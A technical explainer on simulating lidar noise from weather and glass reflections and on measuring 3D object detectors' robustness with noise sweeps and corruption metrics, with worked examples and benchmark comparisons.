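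The model is still in use. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use it for the lidar part of their fog pipeline and derive both coefficients from the visibility V, with α = 3/V and β = 0.046/V. They note that there is no established standard for simulating fog in lidar data.

### How droplet size changes the fog's echo

Two fogs with the same visibility can contain droplets of different sizes and return different amounts of light, so calculating β from visibility alone is a simplification. In *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection*, Shinde, Sharma and colleagues (2024) instead calculated both coefficients from a distribution of droplet sizes. They used Mie theory, which describes how small spheres scatter light, at a laser wavelength of 905 nm.

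For strong fog, α stayed at 0.029 per metre, but β increased about 18-fold, from 0.0011 to 0.0202. With the other settings of Hahner and colleagues unchanged, the fog's echo would begin to exceed the object's at about 28 m instead of about 55 m. The choice of β can therefore matter as much as the choice of visibility.

However, this comparison mixes two different visibilities. An α of 0.029 implies a visibility of about 103 m, but Shinde and colleagues calculated the lower β for 40 m. At 103 m, the visibility formula would give a β of about 0.00045, so the two methods disagree by a factor of about 45.

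The effect on detection was much smaller. Shinde and colleagues trained PV-RCNN++, a hybrid detector, on KITTI scans with simulated fog. The table shows its mAP in strong fog at KITTI's three difficulty levels.

| Source of β | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility formula | 90.78% | 84.76% | 81.92% |
| Droplet sizes | 88.10% | 83.34% | 80.65% |

Detection scores fell by 2.6 points for pedestrians in the easy group and by only 0.8 for cars. The network had trained on simulated fog, so these small losses are weak evidence of how a detector would perform in such fog for the first time.

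### Snow, rain and wet roads

Snowflakes are large enough to block a noticeable part of a beam, so a snow simulator has to place them one by one. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022), the algorithm scatters flakes at random around the sensor for each laser channel. The snowfall rate, up to 2.5 mm per hour, sets their number and size. The algorithm then finds the flakes inside each beam and calculates what share of the beam's width each one blocks, allowing for flakes that hide behind others. Apart from constants shared by all echoes, the strength of an echo is:

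reflectivity × share of the beam / distance²

For example, the simulated beam spreads by 3 milliradians, so it is 15 mm wide at 5 m, where a 5 mm snowflake blocks a third of its width. The model gives snow a reflectivity of 0.9 and divides by the square of the distance, so the flake's echo is 0.9 × (1/3)/5² = 0.012. The other two-thirds of the beam reaches a surface 50 m away that reflects half the light, and the surface's echo is 0.5 × (2/3)/50² = 0.00013. The flake's echo is 90 times stronger, so the simulator moves the point from 50 m to 5 m. At 40 m, the same flake would block only 1/24 of the beam's width, and the surface's echo would be about eight times stronger than the flake's.

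The model leaves beams that hit no snowflake as recorded, so it can alter one point on a car without changing the point next to it. The model is two-dimensional, which probably exaggerates the effect of each flake, because a flake that spans a third of a round beam's width covers only about a ninth of its area.

Hahner and colleagues also simulate wet roads, which they found to be the main cause of lost road points in their real winter data. A thin layer of water acts partly as a mirror and reflects light away from the sensor. The algorithm finds the road surface, calculates how much light would return through a water layer of 0.1 to 1.2 mm, and deletes every point whose echo falls below the noise, so a simulated beam can record nothing.

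The rain model in *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) can also delete points. It fills the sensor's view with spherical drops and traces several rays within each beam. The share of rays that hit drops determines which points the model changes, and it deletes some of these.

### Uneven fog, spray and dirt

The fog model treats fog as equally dense everywhere, but real fog drifts in patches. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) simulates an uneven plume of fog between the sensor and the vehicles. It also tracks light that scatters more than once, which earlier models leave out or replace with a constant.

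The simulator also models the receiver. Each pixel in the simulated lidar contains several tiny detectors, which each register at most one photon at a time and then briefly cannot register another. Strong echoes therefore saturate the detectors. If a detector receives one photon on average in a time step, it fires with probability 1 − exp(−1) = 63%. With three times as much light, the probability rises only to 95%. A bright patch of fog can also leave some detectors unable to respond when the weaker echo from a car arrives.

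Ikeda and colleagues also recorded 7,527 real frames in a car park, with a fog machine and one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from the sensor. They saved the full waveform, the received signal over time before the sensor picks out echoes, which let them check whether the object's echo was among the strongest peaks. The object's peak kept 40 to 70% of its clear-air strength in moderate fog and less than 40% in hard fog.

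| Fog level | Object is the strongest peak | Object is among the top two | Object is among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 26.4% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Hard | 11.6% | 25.5% | 34.9% |

Under the uniform-fog formula, by contrast, if 40% of the light from a car 15 m away survived, the car's echo would be several hundred times stronger than the fog's, and the simulator would keep every point. The comparison is imperfect because Ikeda and colleagues used their own experimental sensor, with dense artificial fog close to it. Even in their easiest fog, the object was missing from the top three peaks on 13% of the beams that should have hit it, so some of the losses may come from the sensor. Still, a uniform-fog simulation may not give the worst case for nearby cars.

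The two weather models from Hahner and colleagues don't include spray from tyres or dirt on the sensor's cover. Spray forms a dense, moving cloud behind a vehicle, unlike uniform fog or evenly scattered flakes. Dirt moves with the sensor, so it affects the same directions in every scan. A tester can approximate dirt by reducing the brightness by a fixed factor in a fixed patch of directions and deleting points that become too weak.

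The simulations also don't fully reproduce the sensor's own processing. The HDL-64E adjusts its brightness scale by an undisclosed rule, so Hahner and colleagues stretch the simulated fog values back to the full range of 0 to 255. Their simulations also omit filters for false points, such as those Hesai offers. Some sensors report more than one echo per pulse, and the HDL-64E can report both the strongest and the last. The last echo is less often from fog, but Hahner and colleagues still found many false points among the last echoes.

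*Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises physics-based models for such simplifications and proposes a simulator that combines physics with learning from data. A learned model can learn effects that the equations leave out, but only if its training data contain them.

### Where ghost points appear

According to *Mapping with Reflection* (2019), glass lets part of a lidar beam through, reflects part like a mirror and scatters only a little back. A lidar pointed in one direction may therefore record the glass, an object behind it, or a mirrored object that appears to be behind it. *GRAR* (Shao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the coated energy-saving glass in modern buildings looks transparent but strongly reflects the near-infrared light that lidars use.

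The glass may be missing from the lidar data. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) reports that ordinary processing of a window scan found no points on the window's surface. A detector can then receive points from a ghost car without any sign of the window that produced it.

A flat reflector puts each ghost point at the mirror image of the real one. Let p be the real point, q any point on the reflecting surface, and n a vector of length 1 at right angles to the surface. The dot product (p − q)·n is the distance from the surface to p, with a sign that shows the side. Subtracting that distance once along n moves p onto the surface, and subtracting it twice moves p equally far to the other side:

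p′ = p − 2((p − q)·n)n

The lidar reports the object at exactly this position, p′. As in the earlier shop-window example, it places the point on the straight line of the original beam, at the full path length a + b, where a is the distance to the spot where the beam hits the glass and b is the distance from that spot to the object. The spot is equally far from p and p′, so p′ lies a distance b behind it. Because the beam leaves the glass at the same angle at which it arrived, p′ also lies on the straight continuation of the original beam.

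For example, a car approaches a T-junction with a glass shopfront 15 m ahead. Let x point forwards and y to the left, with the lidar at (0, 0). Another car is in the next lane, 5 m behind the lidar and 4 m to its left:

- p = (−5, 4), q = (15, 0) and n = (1, 0)
- (p − q)·n = −20
- p′ = (−5, 4) + 40 · (1, 0) = (35, 4)

The car behind appears 35 m ahead, at (35, 4). The beam travels 15.1 m to the glass and another 20.1 m to the car, and the total of 35.2 m matches the distance from the lidar to that point. If both cars drive towards the shop at 10 m/s, the ghost moves towards them at 10 m/s over the ground, like an oncoming car.

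The same formula works for still water, where n points straight up. A headlamp 0.7 m above a puddle appears 0.7 m below the road, so software can remove many such ghosts by discarding points below ground. Flat polished metal also acts as a mirror, but a curved surface, such as the side of a tanker, distorts the image, so the formula no longer applies.

### Adding ghosts in a simulator

*Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a library that adds ghost points to the CARLA simulator. The library assigns a smoothness value to each type of surface. When a beam hits a surface whose smoothness is above a set threshold, such as glass or water, the library calculates the direction of the reflected beam and checks for an object along it. It then replaces a set share of the points on the surface with mirrored ghost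 points. In the published example, it replaces 50% of the points on a glossy wall.

The tester chooses this share by hand. On real glass it depends on the coating, the angle and the brightness of whatever the reflected beam hits. A setting of 50% also leaves many points on the reflector, whereas the window scan had none on the window's surface. A tester should therefore try several shares, including 100%.

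Adding ghosts to a recorded scan is harder. The tester needs to know where the glass is, and the real object must be in the scan. Copying and mirroring the object's points gives the wrong density. In the T-junction example, the real car is 6.4 m from the lidar and its ghost is 35.2 m away, so the copy would contain about (35.2/6.4)² = 30 times as many points as it should. The reflected beam may also reach a different side of the object. If a pedestrian stands between the lidar and a window, the lidar scans one side of them directly and the other by reflection.

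Even a correctly thinned mirror copy of the points is neater than a real reflection. Shao and colleagues, who work with stationary scanners, describe real reflections as incomplete and distorted, partly because light also reflects inside the glass. They warn that training data made by mirroring and thinning points differ substantially from real measurements.

### Recorded ghosts in Ghost-FWL

Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost-FWL*, recorded real ghosts because they considered simulated ones too expensive and physically inaccurate. They used full waveforms from an experimental lidar, which divides each returning signal into up to 700 steps of about one nanosecond. The dataset contains 24,412 labelled frames from ten scenes, four indoors and six outdoors, with the sensor 3 to 20 m from the glass. The team labelled peaks in the waveforms by comparing them with a cleaned 3D map of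 each scene. A peak counted as a ghost if it lay in a marked zone behind glass and matched nothing on the map.

A neural network then learned to classify each peak as an object, glass, a ghost or noise. In three scenes not used in training, it found 75.1% of the ghost peaks. After the peaks were converted to a point cloud, 91.8% of the ghost points were gone.

To measure the effect on detection, the team ran PV-RCNN, an earlier version of the detector in the fog study, on 102 frames with pedestrians near glass. With a common setting that keeps the three strongest peaks per beam, the detector mistook 67.9% of the ghosts for pedestrians. After ghost removal, it mistook 1.34%.

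These results show how badly ghosts can mislead a detector, but they come from a small test in four scenes, three of them indoors. None of the scores measures how many real points or pedestrians the filter removed by mistake. The evidence for water and metal consists of example images.

Older removal methods find the glass, mirror each suspicious point back across it and check whether a similar object exists there. This works for a stationary scanner that scans in all directions. Ikeda and colleagues point out that automotive lidars typically cover only 80 to 120°, so the real object is often out of view. In the T-junction example, a forward-facing lidar with a 120° view records the ghost almost straight ahead but cannot detect the real car behind the sensor. The check finds no match, so the ghost stays in the data.

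Ikeda and colleagues call geometric detection of false reflections infeasible for mobile lidar. That claim is too strong for cars with all-round lidar coverage, which could detect both the ghost and the real object. The car would still have to match two sparse sets of points from a moving object, possibly showing different sides of it, and another vehicle could block the direct view.

Comparing two echoes from the same beam can reveal glass even when the real object being reflected is out of view. *Mapping with Reflection* infers glass wherever the strongest and last echoes differ, except where a beam clips the edge of an object. Fog and smoke also make the two echoes differ, so the rule is unreliable in bad weather.

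Once the network is trained, waveform analysis needs neither a view of the real object nor a map, but it is not yet practical on the road. Most commercial lidars output only points, without the waveforms this method needs. The Ghost-FWL network also processed only 2.35 full frames per second on a workstation graphics card, while the ATX lidar produces ten.

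## Running a noise sweep and reading the accuracy curve

Testing a detector on one corrupted copy of a dataset measures its accuracy at one noise level. A noise sweep repeats the test at rising noise levels, with everything else held fixed, to produce a curve of accuracy against noise. The curve helps an engineer judge how much noise the detector can tolerate beyond what a working sensor produces, and whether its accuracy falls gradually or suddenly past that point.

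### Setting up the sweep

1. Fix the detector. Use the same trained weights and software settings at every level.
2. Fix the data. Run every level on the same validation scans.
3. Fix the confidence threshold. AP doesn't need one, but counts of missed objects and false detections do. Choose it on clean scans and keep it, because a car can't retune its threshold for noise it hasn't measured.
4. Choose the levels. Include zero, the sensor's rated noise and a few multiples of it.
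5. Repeat each level with several random seeds.
6. Score each class and distance band separately.
7. Plot the scores against the noise in a physical unit, with error bars.

A tester can start with the sensor's data sheet when choosing noise levels. Hesai's *AT128P User Manual* gives a precision of 3 cm (one standard deviation), so a sweep could use 0, 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 cm, up to four times the rating. Other ratings depend on distance. For a dark surface, Ouster's *os1 rev6 datasheet* lists 1 cm between 1 and 20 m, 2 cm between 20 and 50 m, and 5 cm beyond that. Constant noise of 3 cm would be three times this sensor's rating at 10 m but only 60% of it at 60 m. For such a sensor, the tester should instead multiply the rating at each point's distance by ½, 1, 2 and 4.

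Sweeping one kind of noise at a time shows which kind lowers accuracy. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests a detector that also receives object positions from other vehicles. The study varies each of four position and rotation errors with the others at zero, then combines them. The largest errors, 2 m and 0.3 radians, match common positioning faults, and the position steps are smaller at the low end. The same design would suit range noise and dropout in lidar.

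Testers should also check that each noise level is really stronger than the one before. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection in aerial rescue images, pairs each corruption with a measurable image property that must either rise at every level or fall at every level. Eight of its nine corruptions passed this check directly. For lidar, the property could be the median distance that points move or the number of points left in each labelled box.

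*AegisBench* derives each random seed from the image, the corruption, the severity level and one global number. Anyone can therefore regenerate identical test data, or change the global number to repeat the test with new noise. Two detectors should be compared on the same noisy scans, so that neither benefits from noise that happens to be easier.

Suppose five seeds give AP scores of 71.2, 70.8, 71.5, 70.9 and 71.1%. The mean is 71.1% and the standard deviation is 0.27 points, so the standard error of the mean is 0.27/√5 = 0.12 points. With only five repeats, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean, or ±0.3 points.

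That interval covers only the randomness of the added noise, not how much the score would vary with a different set of streets, which is often the larger uncertainty. To estimate that variation, a tester can repeatedly draw whole drives at random from the dataset, with replacement, and score the detector on each selection. Drawing single scans instead would make the error bars too short, because neighbouring scans contain the same cars.

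Scoring each class separately reveals poor results that an average can hide. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* reports a mean gain of 4.03 points in AP under corruption across twelve combinations of dataset, detector and class. In one of them, pedestrian detection by PointRCNN on the ONCE driving dataset, AP fell from 4.19% to 3.87%. The study used one corrupted copy of each scan, so this 0.32-point loss may be no larger than the variation between random draws. The low AP matters more than the loss, because the detector was nearly useless for pedestrians both before and after the change.

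Overall recall may fall only slightly when noise makes a detector miss many more distant cars. Suppose 80% of the labelled cars are nearby, and the detector finds 90% of those and 60% of the distant ones. Its overall recall is 84%. If noise halves recall for distant cars and leaves recall for nearby cars unchanged, the overall figure drops only to 78%.

The horizontal axis needs a unit that an engineer can compare with a data sheet. If the axis is numbered from 1 to 5, a reader can't tell whether accuracy starts to collapse at 3 cm or 30 cm of noise. *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025) notes that there is surprisingly little earlier work on 3D perception under physically accurate sensor noise.

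### Summarising a sweep in one number

Researchers often reduce a sweep to a single score so they can rank detectors. In the formulas below, AP is in percent, AP_s is the AP at level s, S is the number of levels, and Σ sums over the levels of one noise type.

| Summary | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted AP (AP_cor) | Mean AP over all noise types and levels | Higher |
| Relative corruption error (RCE) | (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean | Lower |
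| Corruption error (CE) | Σ(100 − AP_s) / Σ(100 − AP_s of a baseline detector) | Lower |
| Mean corruption error (mCE) | Mean CE over noise types | Lower |
| Resilience rate (RR) | ΣAP_s / (S × AP_clean) | Higher |
| Mean resilience rate (mRR) | Mean RR over noise types | Higher |

Dong and colleagues use the first two measures. Corruption error comes from image classification, where *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) divided a model's errors by a baseline's because some corruptions are harder than others. Kong and colleagues adapted corruption error to lidar, using the CenterPoint detector as the baseline, and added the resilience rate.

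The following AP scores, in percent, are invented:

| | Clean | Range noise 3 cm | 6 cm | 12 cm | Dropout 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80 | 78 | 72 | 54 | 78 | 72 | 60 |
| Detector B | 70 | 69 | 66 | 60 | 68 | 65 | 59 |
| Baseline | 72 | 66 | 60 | 48 | 70 | 64 | 52 |

For detector A under range noise:

- CE = (22 + 28 + 46) / (34 + 40 + 52) = 96/126 = 76%
- RR = (78 + 72 + 54) / (3 × 80) = 204/240 = 85%

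The same arithmetic gives the other summaries:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AP_cor | 69.0% | 64.5% |
| RCE | 13.8% | 7.9% |
| CE, range noise | 76% | 83% |
| CE, dropout | 79% | 95% |
| mCE | 78% | 89% |
| mRR | 86% | 92% |

Detector A does better on AP_cor and mCE, while detector B does better on RCE and mRR. A starts ten points higher and loses more, but its average under noise is still higher. When every noise type has the same number of levels, RCE and mRR add up to 100%, so reporting both adds no information.

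Absolute accuracy matters more than the relative drop when choosing a detector. A detector with an AP of 10% at every noise level would have a resilience rate of 100% but would be useless on the road. The relative drop is more helpful for finding out how much of a detector's error the noise causes.

Even the detector with the higher absolute average can be the wrong choice. At 12 cm of range noise, B scores 60 and A scores 54. With a sensor rated at 3 cm, A would be the better choice in normal operation, but B would be better after a fault that raised the noise to 12 cm.

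A similar reversal occurs in real results. On KITTI-C, Dong and colleagues found that PV-RCNN had a higher AP_cor than SECOND, 72.59% against 70.45%, but SECOND had the smaller relative drop, 13.65% against 13.99%. Without error bars, a gap of a third of a point is too small to support a ranking. Their text also gives PointRCNN a relative drop of 13.61%, the best of the six lidar-only detectors, but the AP scores in their table imply 15.9%, which would put it fourth. Recalculating a summary from the underlying scores can catch such errors.

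Papers also use the name "mean corruption error" (mCE) for different quantities. Li and colleagues define corruption error as the difference between clean and corrupted accuracy, without a baseline. By that definition, A's mCE is 11 points and B's is 5.5, so their ranking reverses. The review by Song and colleagues describes this difference alongside RCE.

The choice of severity levels can change a summary score as much as the choice of formula. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* defines mRR without summing over severity levels and reports lidar results only for the heavy level. If the invented example included only the strongest level of each noise type, A's mRR would fall from 86% to 71% and B's from 92% to 85%.

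Corruption error also depends on the baseline. Kong and colleagues, who use CenterPoint as the baseline, report an mCE for SECOND of 95.9% on their corrupted KITTI data and 121.4% on their corrupted Waymo data. SECOND made fewer errors than CenterPoint on KITTI and more on Waymo, but we can't tell from the ratio which detector changed. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* uses a different baseline, MinkowskiNet, for networks that label individual points, so its mCE values aren't comparable with those for detectors.

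An earlier version of the image benchmark, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), also defines a relative corruption error, which divides a network's drop in accuracy by the baseline's drop. Under dropout, detector A and the baseline each lose a total of 30 points across the three levels, so A scores 100%, even though it is more accurate than the baseline at every level.

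An average over many corruptions may also be a poor measure of how a detector handles sensor noise. AP_cor on KITTI-C includes snow, stretched objects and fast-moving cars. Detectors that use cameras face additional corruptions, so Dong and colleagues warn against comparing AP_cor between different kinds of detector. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), for example, uses AP_cor and RCE to evaluate a method for repairing corrupted sensor data. The lidar-only version of the method has a smaller overall effect, but it improves accuracy under all three types of lidar noise. For range noise, the Gaussian noise results are a better starting point than the average.

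### What AP hides

A fall in AP doesn't reveal whether the detector missed objects, put boxes in the wrong place or changed its confidence scores. Geometry can help to narrow this down. If a predicted box has the same size as the true box, of length l, but sits a distance d too far forward, the boxes share a length of l − d and together cover l + d. Their other dimensions cancel out:

IoU = (l − d) / (l + d)

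Solving for d gives the largest shift that still passes a threshold t:

d = l · (1 − t) / (1 + t)

The predicted box for a 4 m long car can shift lengthwise by up to 4 × 0.3/1.7 = 0.71 m and still meet KITTI's overlap threshold of 0.7. For a pedestrian box 0.8 m long, with a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 0.8 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.27 m. The limits are smaller for sideways shifts, at 0.32 m for a car 1.8 m wide and 0.20 m for a pedestrian 0.6 m wide.

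Independent errors largely average out, so range noise of 10 cm would shift the average of 12 points on a pedestrian by only about 3 cm, far below these limits. If AP falls sharply at such noise levels, missed objects and changed confidence scores are more likely causes than this shift.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, some boxes barely pass on clean data. A car box that is already 0.65 m off has an IoU of 0.72, and another 6 cm makes it fail. Second, the network doesn't simply fit a box to the average of the points, so small changes in its input can produce a badly placed box.

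Li and colleagues found signs of such misplacement when they sorted predicted boxes by type of error. Under Gaussian noise in distance, the share of boxes that overlapped a real object of the right class, but too little to count as correct, rose from 9.8% to 14.5%, while the share of correct boxes fell only from 43.8% to 42.4%. These are shares of all predicted boxes, many of which touched no real object, so we can't tell from them how much of the AP loss came from misplacement.

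A tester can check whether the detector is misplacing cars or failing to find them by scoring the same predictions again with a looser IoU threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, an otherwise exact box for a 4 m car can be off by up to 1.33 m along its length and still count as a match. If most of the lost AP returns, the detector is still finding the cars but misplacing them. If it doesn't, the detector is missing them or ranking them below false detections.

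AP can also stay constant when noise makes a car miss more objects, because AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. In the invented scene from the first section, the detector finds three cars with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. If noise lowers every confidence by 0.15, the order stays the same and AP remains 0.69. But a self-driving car that ignores detections below 0.5 now responds to two cars instead of three.

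Two further curves, recall at the fixed confidence threshold and the retention rate, show such losses. The retention rate is the share of objects detected in the clean scan that the detector still finds after corruption. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians in clean scans and 76 in noisy ones, but only 70 of those 76 were among the original 80. Recall has fallen by only 4 percentage points, but the retention rate is 70/80 = 87.5% because the detector missed ten pedestrians it had found before the noise was added.

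### Counting false detections separately

AP gives little weight to false detections with low confidence. In the same invented scene, the least confident correct box has a confidence of 0.60. Ten more false boxes at 0.55 would leave AP unchanged, because they come after the last correct box in the ranking. A car with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would treat all ten as real and might brake for them.

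The sweep needs a separate curve for the number of false detections per scan at the fixed threshold. Even one false box in every 100 scans adds up to 360 an hour if the lidar scans ten times a second. Software that tracks objects over time can discard many boxes that appear in only one scan, so the tester should also record how long each false detection persists.

Counts per scan are easier to interpret than shares of all boxes, because a share can fall just from a rise in the number of other boxes. Li and colleagues define "missed detections" as predicted boxes that overlap no labelled object, which many other testers would call false detections. Incomplete labels can inflate the count of these boxes. KITTI labels only objects in front of the car, so a correct detection behind it has no label to match.

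### Common errors in reading the curve

An average over severity levels can hide a sudden fall in accuracy. Li and colleagues measured the AP lost at each of five levels, averaged over several detectors. The table shows their results for cars, in percentage points.

| Corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning patches of the scene | 5.2 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 35.8 | 14.4 |
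| Cutting patches out of objects | 6.0 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 20.3 | 23.6 | 15.5 |
| Simulated rain | 27.1 | 26.8 | 25.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 26.5 |

On average, thinning patches of the scene is slightly less harmful than cutting patches out of objects. But at the strongest level, thinning lowers accuracy by 12 points more, and more than half of that loss appears between levels 4 and 5. A tester who finds such a jump should test more levels around it, since the curve between tested levels is a guess.

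A more useful summary is the noise level at which AP has fallen by a chosen amount. In the invented example, detector A has lost a tenth of its clean AP at 6 cm of noise. Detector B loses the same fraction at about 9 cm, assuming its AP falls in a straight line between 6 and 12 cm. Engineers can compare these noise levels directly with a sensor's rating.

A detector can have a flat accuracy curve without being robust. In the rain results, accuracy hardly changes from level 1 to level 5, but only because the mildest rain already lowers it by 27 points. One explanation from Li and colleagues is that many KITTI points have a brightness of zero, which the simulator treats the same way at every level. Without the clean result at the start of the curve, a reader could mistake its flatness for resistance to rain.

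Even a curve that stays flat from the clean result onwards shows accuracy only at the noise levels tested. Detector A loses 2 points at 3 cm, so a sweep that ended there would have made it look robust. Extending a straight line through the 3 cm and 6 cm results to 12 cm predicts an AP of 60%, but the measured AP is 54%.

A flat accuracy curve for one kind of noise does not show that a detector will tolerate another, even when a measurement suggests that both are equally strong. In *AegisBench*, smoke and dust at the strongest level reduced image contrast to almost the same value, but the same detector had a recall of 0.391 under one and 0.058 under the other. For lidar, a sweep of independent range noise does not test calibration offsets, ghost points or combinations of faults. Kong and colleagues list the lack of combined corruptions as a limitation of their benchmark.

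## What noise tests have found about current detectors

In recent tests, detectors performed well despite random loss of points and range noise of a few centimetres. They performed badly when an error distorted the whole scan or removed a large part of it. Results for weather vary widely, as do rankings of network designs. Almost all of these results come from simulated noise.

### Which errors cost the most accuracy

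*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, from September 2026, presents RoboDistill, a detector that combines lidar with cameras, and also reports scores for a lidar-only version on nuScenes-C. The table compares the lidar-only version with results that Dong and colleagues published in 2023 for CenterPoint on nuScenes-C and for six lidar-only detectors on KITTI-C. The top row gives clean scores, and the other rows give the drop from the clean score in percentage points, averaged over five severity levels. The nuScenes scores are mAP over ten classes, and the KITTI scores are AP for cars at moderate difficulty.

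| Corruption | RoboDistill, lidar only (nuScenes-C, 2026) | CenterPoint (nuScenes-C, 2023) | Mean of six detectors (KITTI-C, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 65.1 | 59.3 | 81.2 |
| Narrower field of view | 17.8 | 38.4 | not tested |
| Error in motion correction | 14.9 | 48.3 | not tested |
| Fast-moving objects | 8.0 | 15.0 | 28.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.3 | 13.5 | 16.9 |
| Patches cut out | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
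| Crosstalk | 2.0 | 2.6 | 9.3 |
| Random loss of points | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Fog | 1.2 | 15.5 | 13.3 |
| Rain | 1.1 | 3.2 | 38.0 |
| Uniform noise | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 3.4 | 37.7 |
| Impulse noise | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The two errors that lowered detection scores most on nuScenes-C in 2023 still do so in 2026, although the losses have shrunk. The first is a narrower field of view, which hides objects completely, so no network could avoid most of that loss. The second is an error in motion correction, which misplaces the earlier scans that a detector merges with the current one, so a parked car can appear in several places at once. This error cut CenterPoint's score from 59.3 to 11.0, but cut the lidar-only RoboDistill's only from 65.1 to 50.2. Some of that improvement may come from RoboDistill's training, in which an image network already trained on the benchmark's corruption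 types guided the lidar network.

Random loss of points lowered scores by less than 2 percentage points in all three columns. Losing whole beams lowers them much more. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, from March 2026, removed beams from the 32-beam nuScenes lidar data and tested BEVFusion, a widely used lidar-camera detector. Its mAP fell from 68.5% with all 32 beams to 56.9% with 16, 47.3% with four and 11.3% with one, even though the cameras kept working.

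Mild range noise does little harm by comparison. On KITTI-C, uniform noise lowered scores by an average of 3.5 points. That is about twice the drop from random point loss, half the drop from missing patches and a tenth of the drop from snow. Gaussian noise, which is stronger at the same nominal size, lowered scores by 16.9 points.

Most of the loss under Gaussian noise must come from the higher noise levels. Over five levels, the losses add up to about 85 points for Gaussian noise and 17 for uniform noise. If Gaussian noise of 2 and 4 cm does no more damage than uniform noise of a similar standard deviation, those two levels account for at most 17 points. The other three, at 6, 8 and 10 cm, then account for at least 22 points each on average. The average loss under Gaussian noise therefore reflects a faulty sensor more than one working within its rating.

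### Why weather results disagree

Rain and snow caused the largest drops in detection accuracy on KITTI-C but only small ones on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on nuScenes handle bad weather better because that dataset includes rainy scenes.

The choice of simulator matters at least as much. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, also tested CenterPoint in simulated snow on nuScenes (BEV, or bird's-eye view, is the top-down map in which many detectors combine sensor data). Its mAP fell from 54.7% at the mildest level to 1.3% at the strongest, and averaged 27.9%. Dong and colleagues report 55.9% for CenterPoint in snow. The clean scores in the two studies differ by only 3 points, so most of the gap must come from differences in the simulated snow.

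Dong and colleagues used a physical model of snowfall, whereas Zhang and colleagues deleted points at random, jittered the rest and added false ones. Both groups nevertheless call their weather settings nuScenes-C.

Scores for beam loss also seem inconsistent. In the March 2026 study, BEVFusion scored 55.8% with 8 of 32 beams left, but 66.8% under the heavy level of Robo3D's "beam missing" corruption. If that level also leaves 8 beams, the two scores should be close. The gap would make sense if the corrupted files drop 8 beams instead of keeping 8, or if they drop beams only from the newest of the merged scans.

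### How network designs compare

The most controlled recent comparison covers segmentation networks, which label individual points. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, also from September 2026, retrained every network under one protocol, using only clean data, and then tested each on Robo3D's eight corruptions at three levels.

The accuracy measure is mean IoU (mIoU), which is the number of correctly labelled points in a class divided by the number that either the network or the annotators assigned to that class, averaged over classes. Mean corruption error (mCE) is measured relative to MinkowskiNet, which is set at 100%, and lower is better.

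| Network | Input | nuScenes clean mIoU | nuScenes-C mCE | SemanticKITTI clean mIoU | SemanticKITTI-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP-NeXt | Mixed | 77.1% | 105.7% | 65.1% | 105.9% |
| WaffleIron | Points | 76.1% | 106.7% | 65.8% | 109.5% |
| Cylinder3D | Voxels | 76.1% | 111.8% | 63.2% | 103.3% |
| FRNet | Range image | 75.1% | 103.7% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| MinkowskiNet | Voxels | 73.5% | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
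| CENet | Range image | 73.3% | 112.8% | 62.6% | 103.4% |
| SPVCNN | Mixed | 72.6% | 106.7% | 65.3% | 100.3% |

A range image is a flat picture of the scan in which each pixel holds a distance. In 2023, Kong and colleagues tested 34 detection and segmentation networks and found that those using voxels, alone or combined with points, were clearly more robust than those using range images. The newer results weaken that conclusion. FRNet uses a range image, yet it had a lower corruption error than the voxel-based Cylinder3D on both datasets, which the study attributes to FRNet keeping features for individual points alongside the image. CENet, which also uses a range image, had the highest error on nuScenes-C, so the type of input alone predicts little about robustness.

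Results for single corruptions vary even more. Under Robo3D's "motion blur", which on nuScenes is independent noise of 20 to 40 cm, MinkowskiNet scored 73.4% and HARP-NeXt 34.9%. Under crosstalk, HARP-NeXt scored higher, with 67.3% against MinkowskiNet's 26.6%.

On nuScenes, MinkowskiNet lost only 0.1 points to noise of at least 20 cm, while SPVCNN, which also uses voxels, lost 14.2 points. The study attributes MinkowskiNet's resistance to the way voxels pool neighbouring points. If that were the whole explanation, the network should also resist noise on SemanticKITTI, but motion blur there cut its score from 64.3% to 32.9%. The 0.1-point loss is surprising enough that anyone relying on it should first check the corrupted files.

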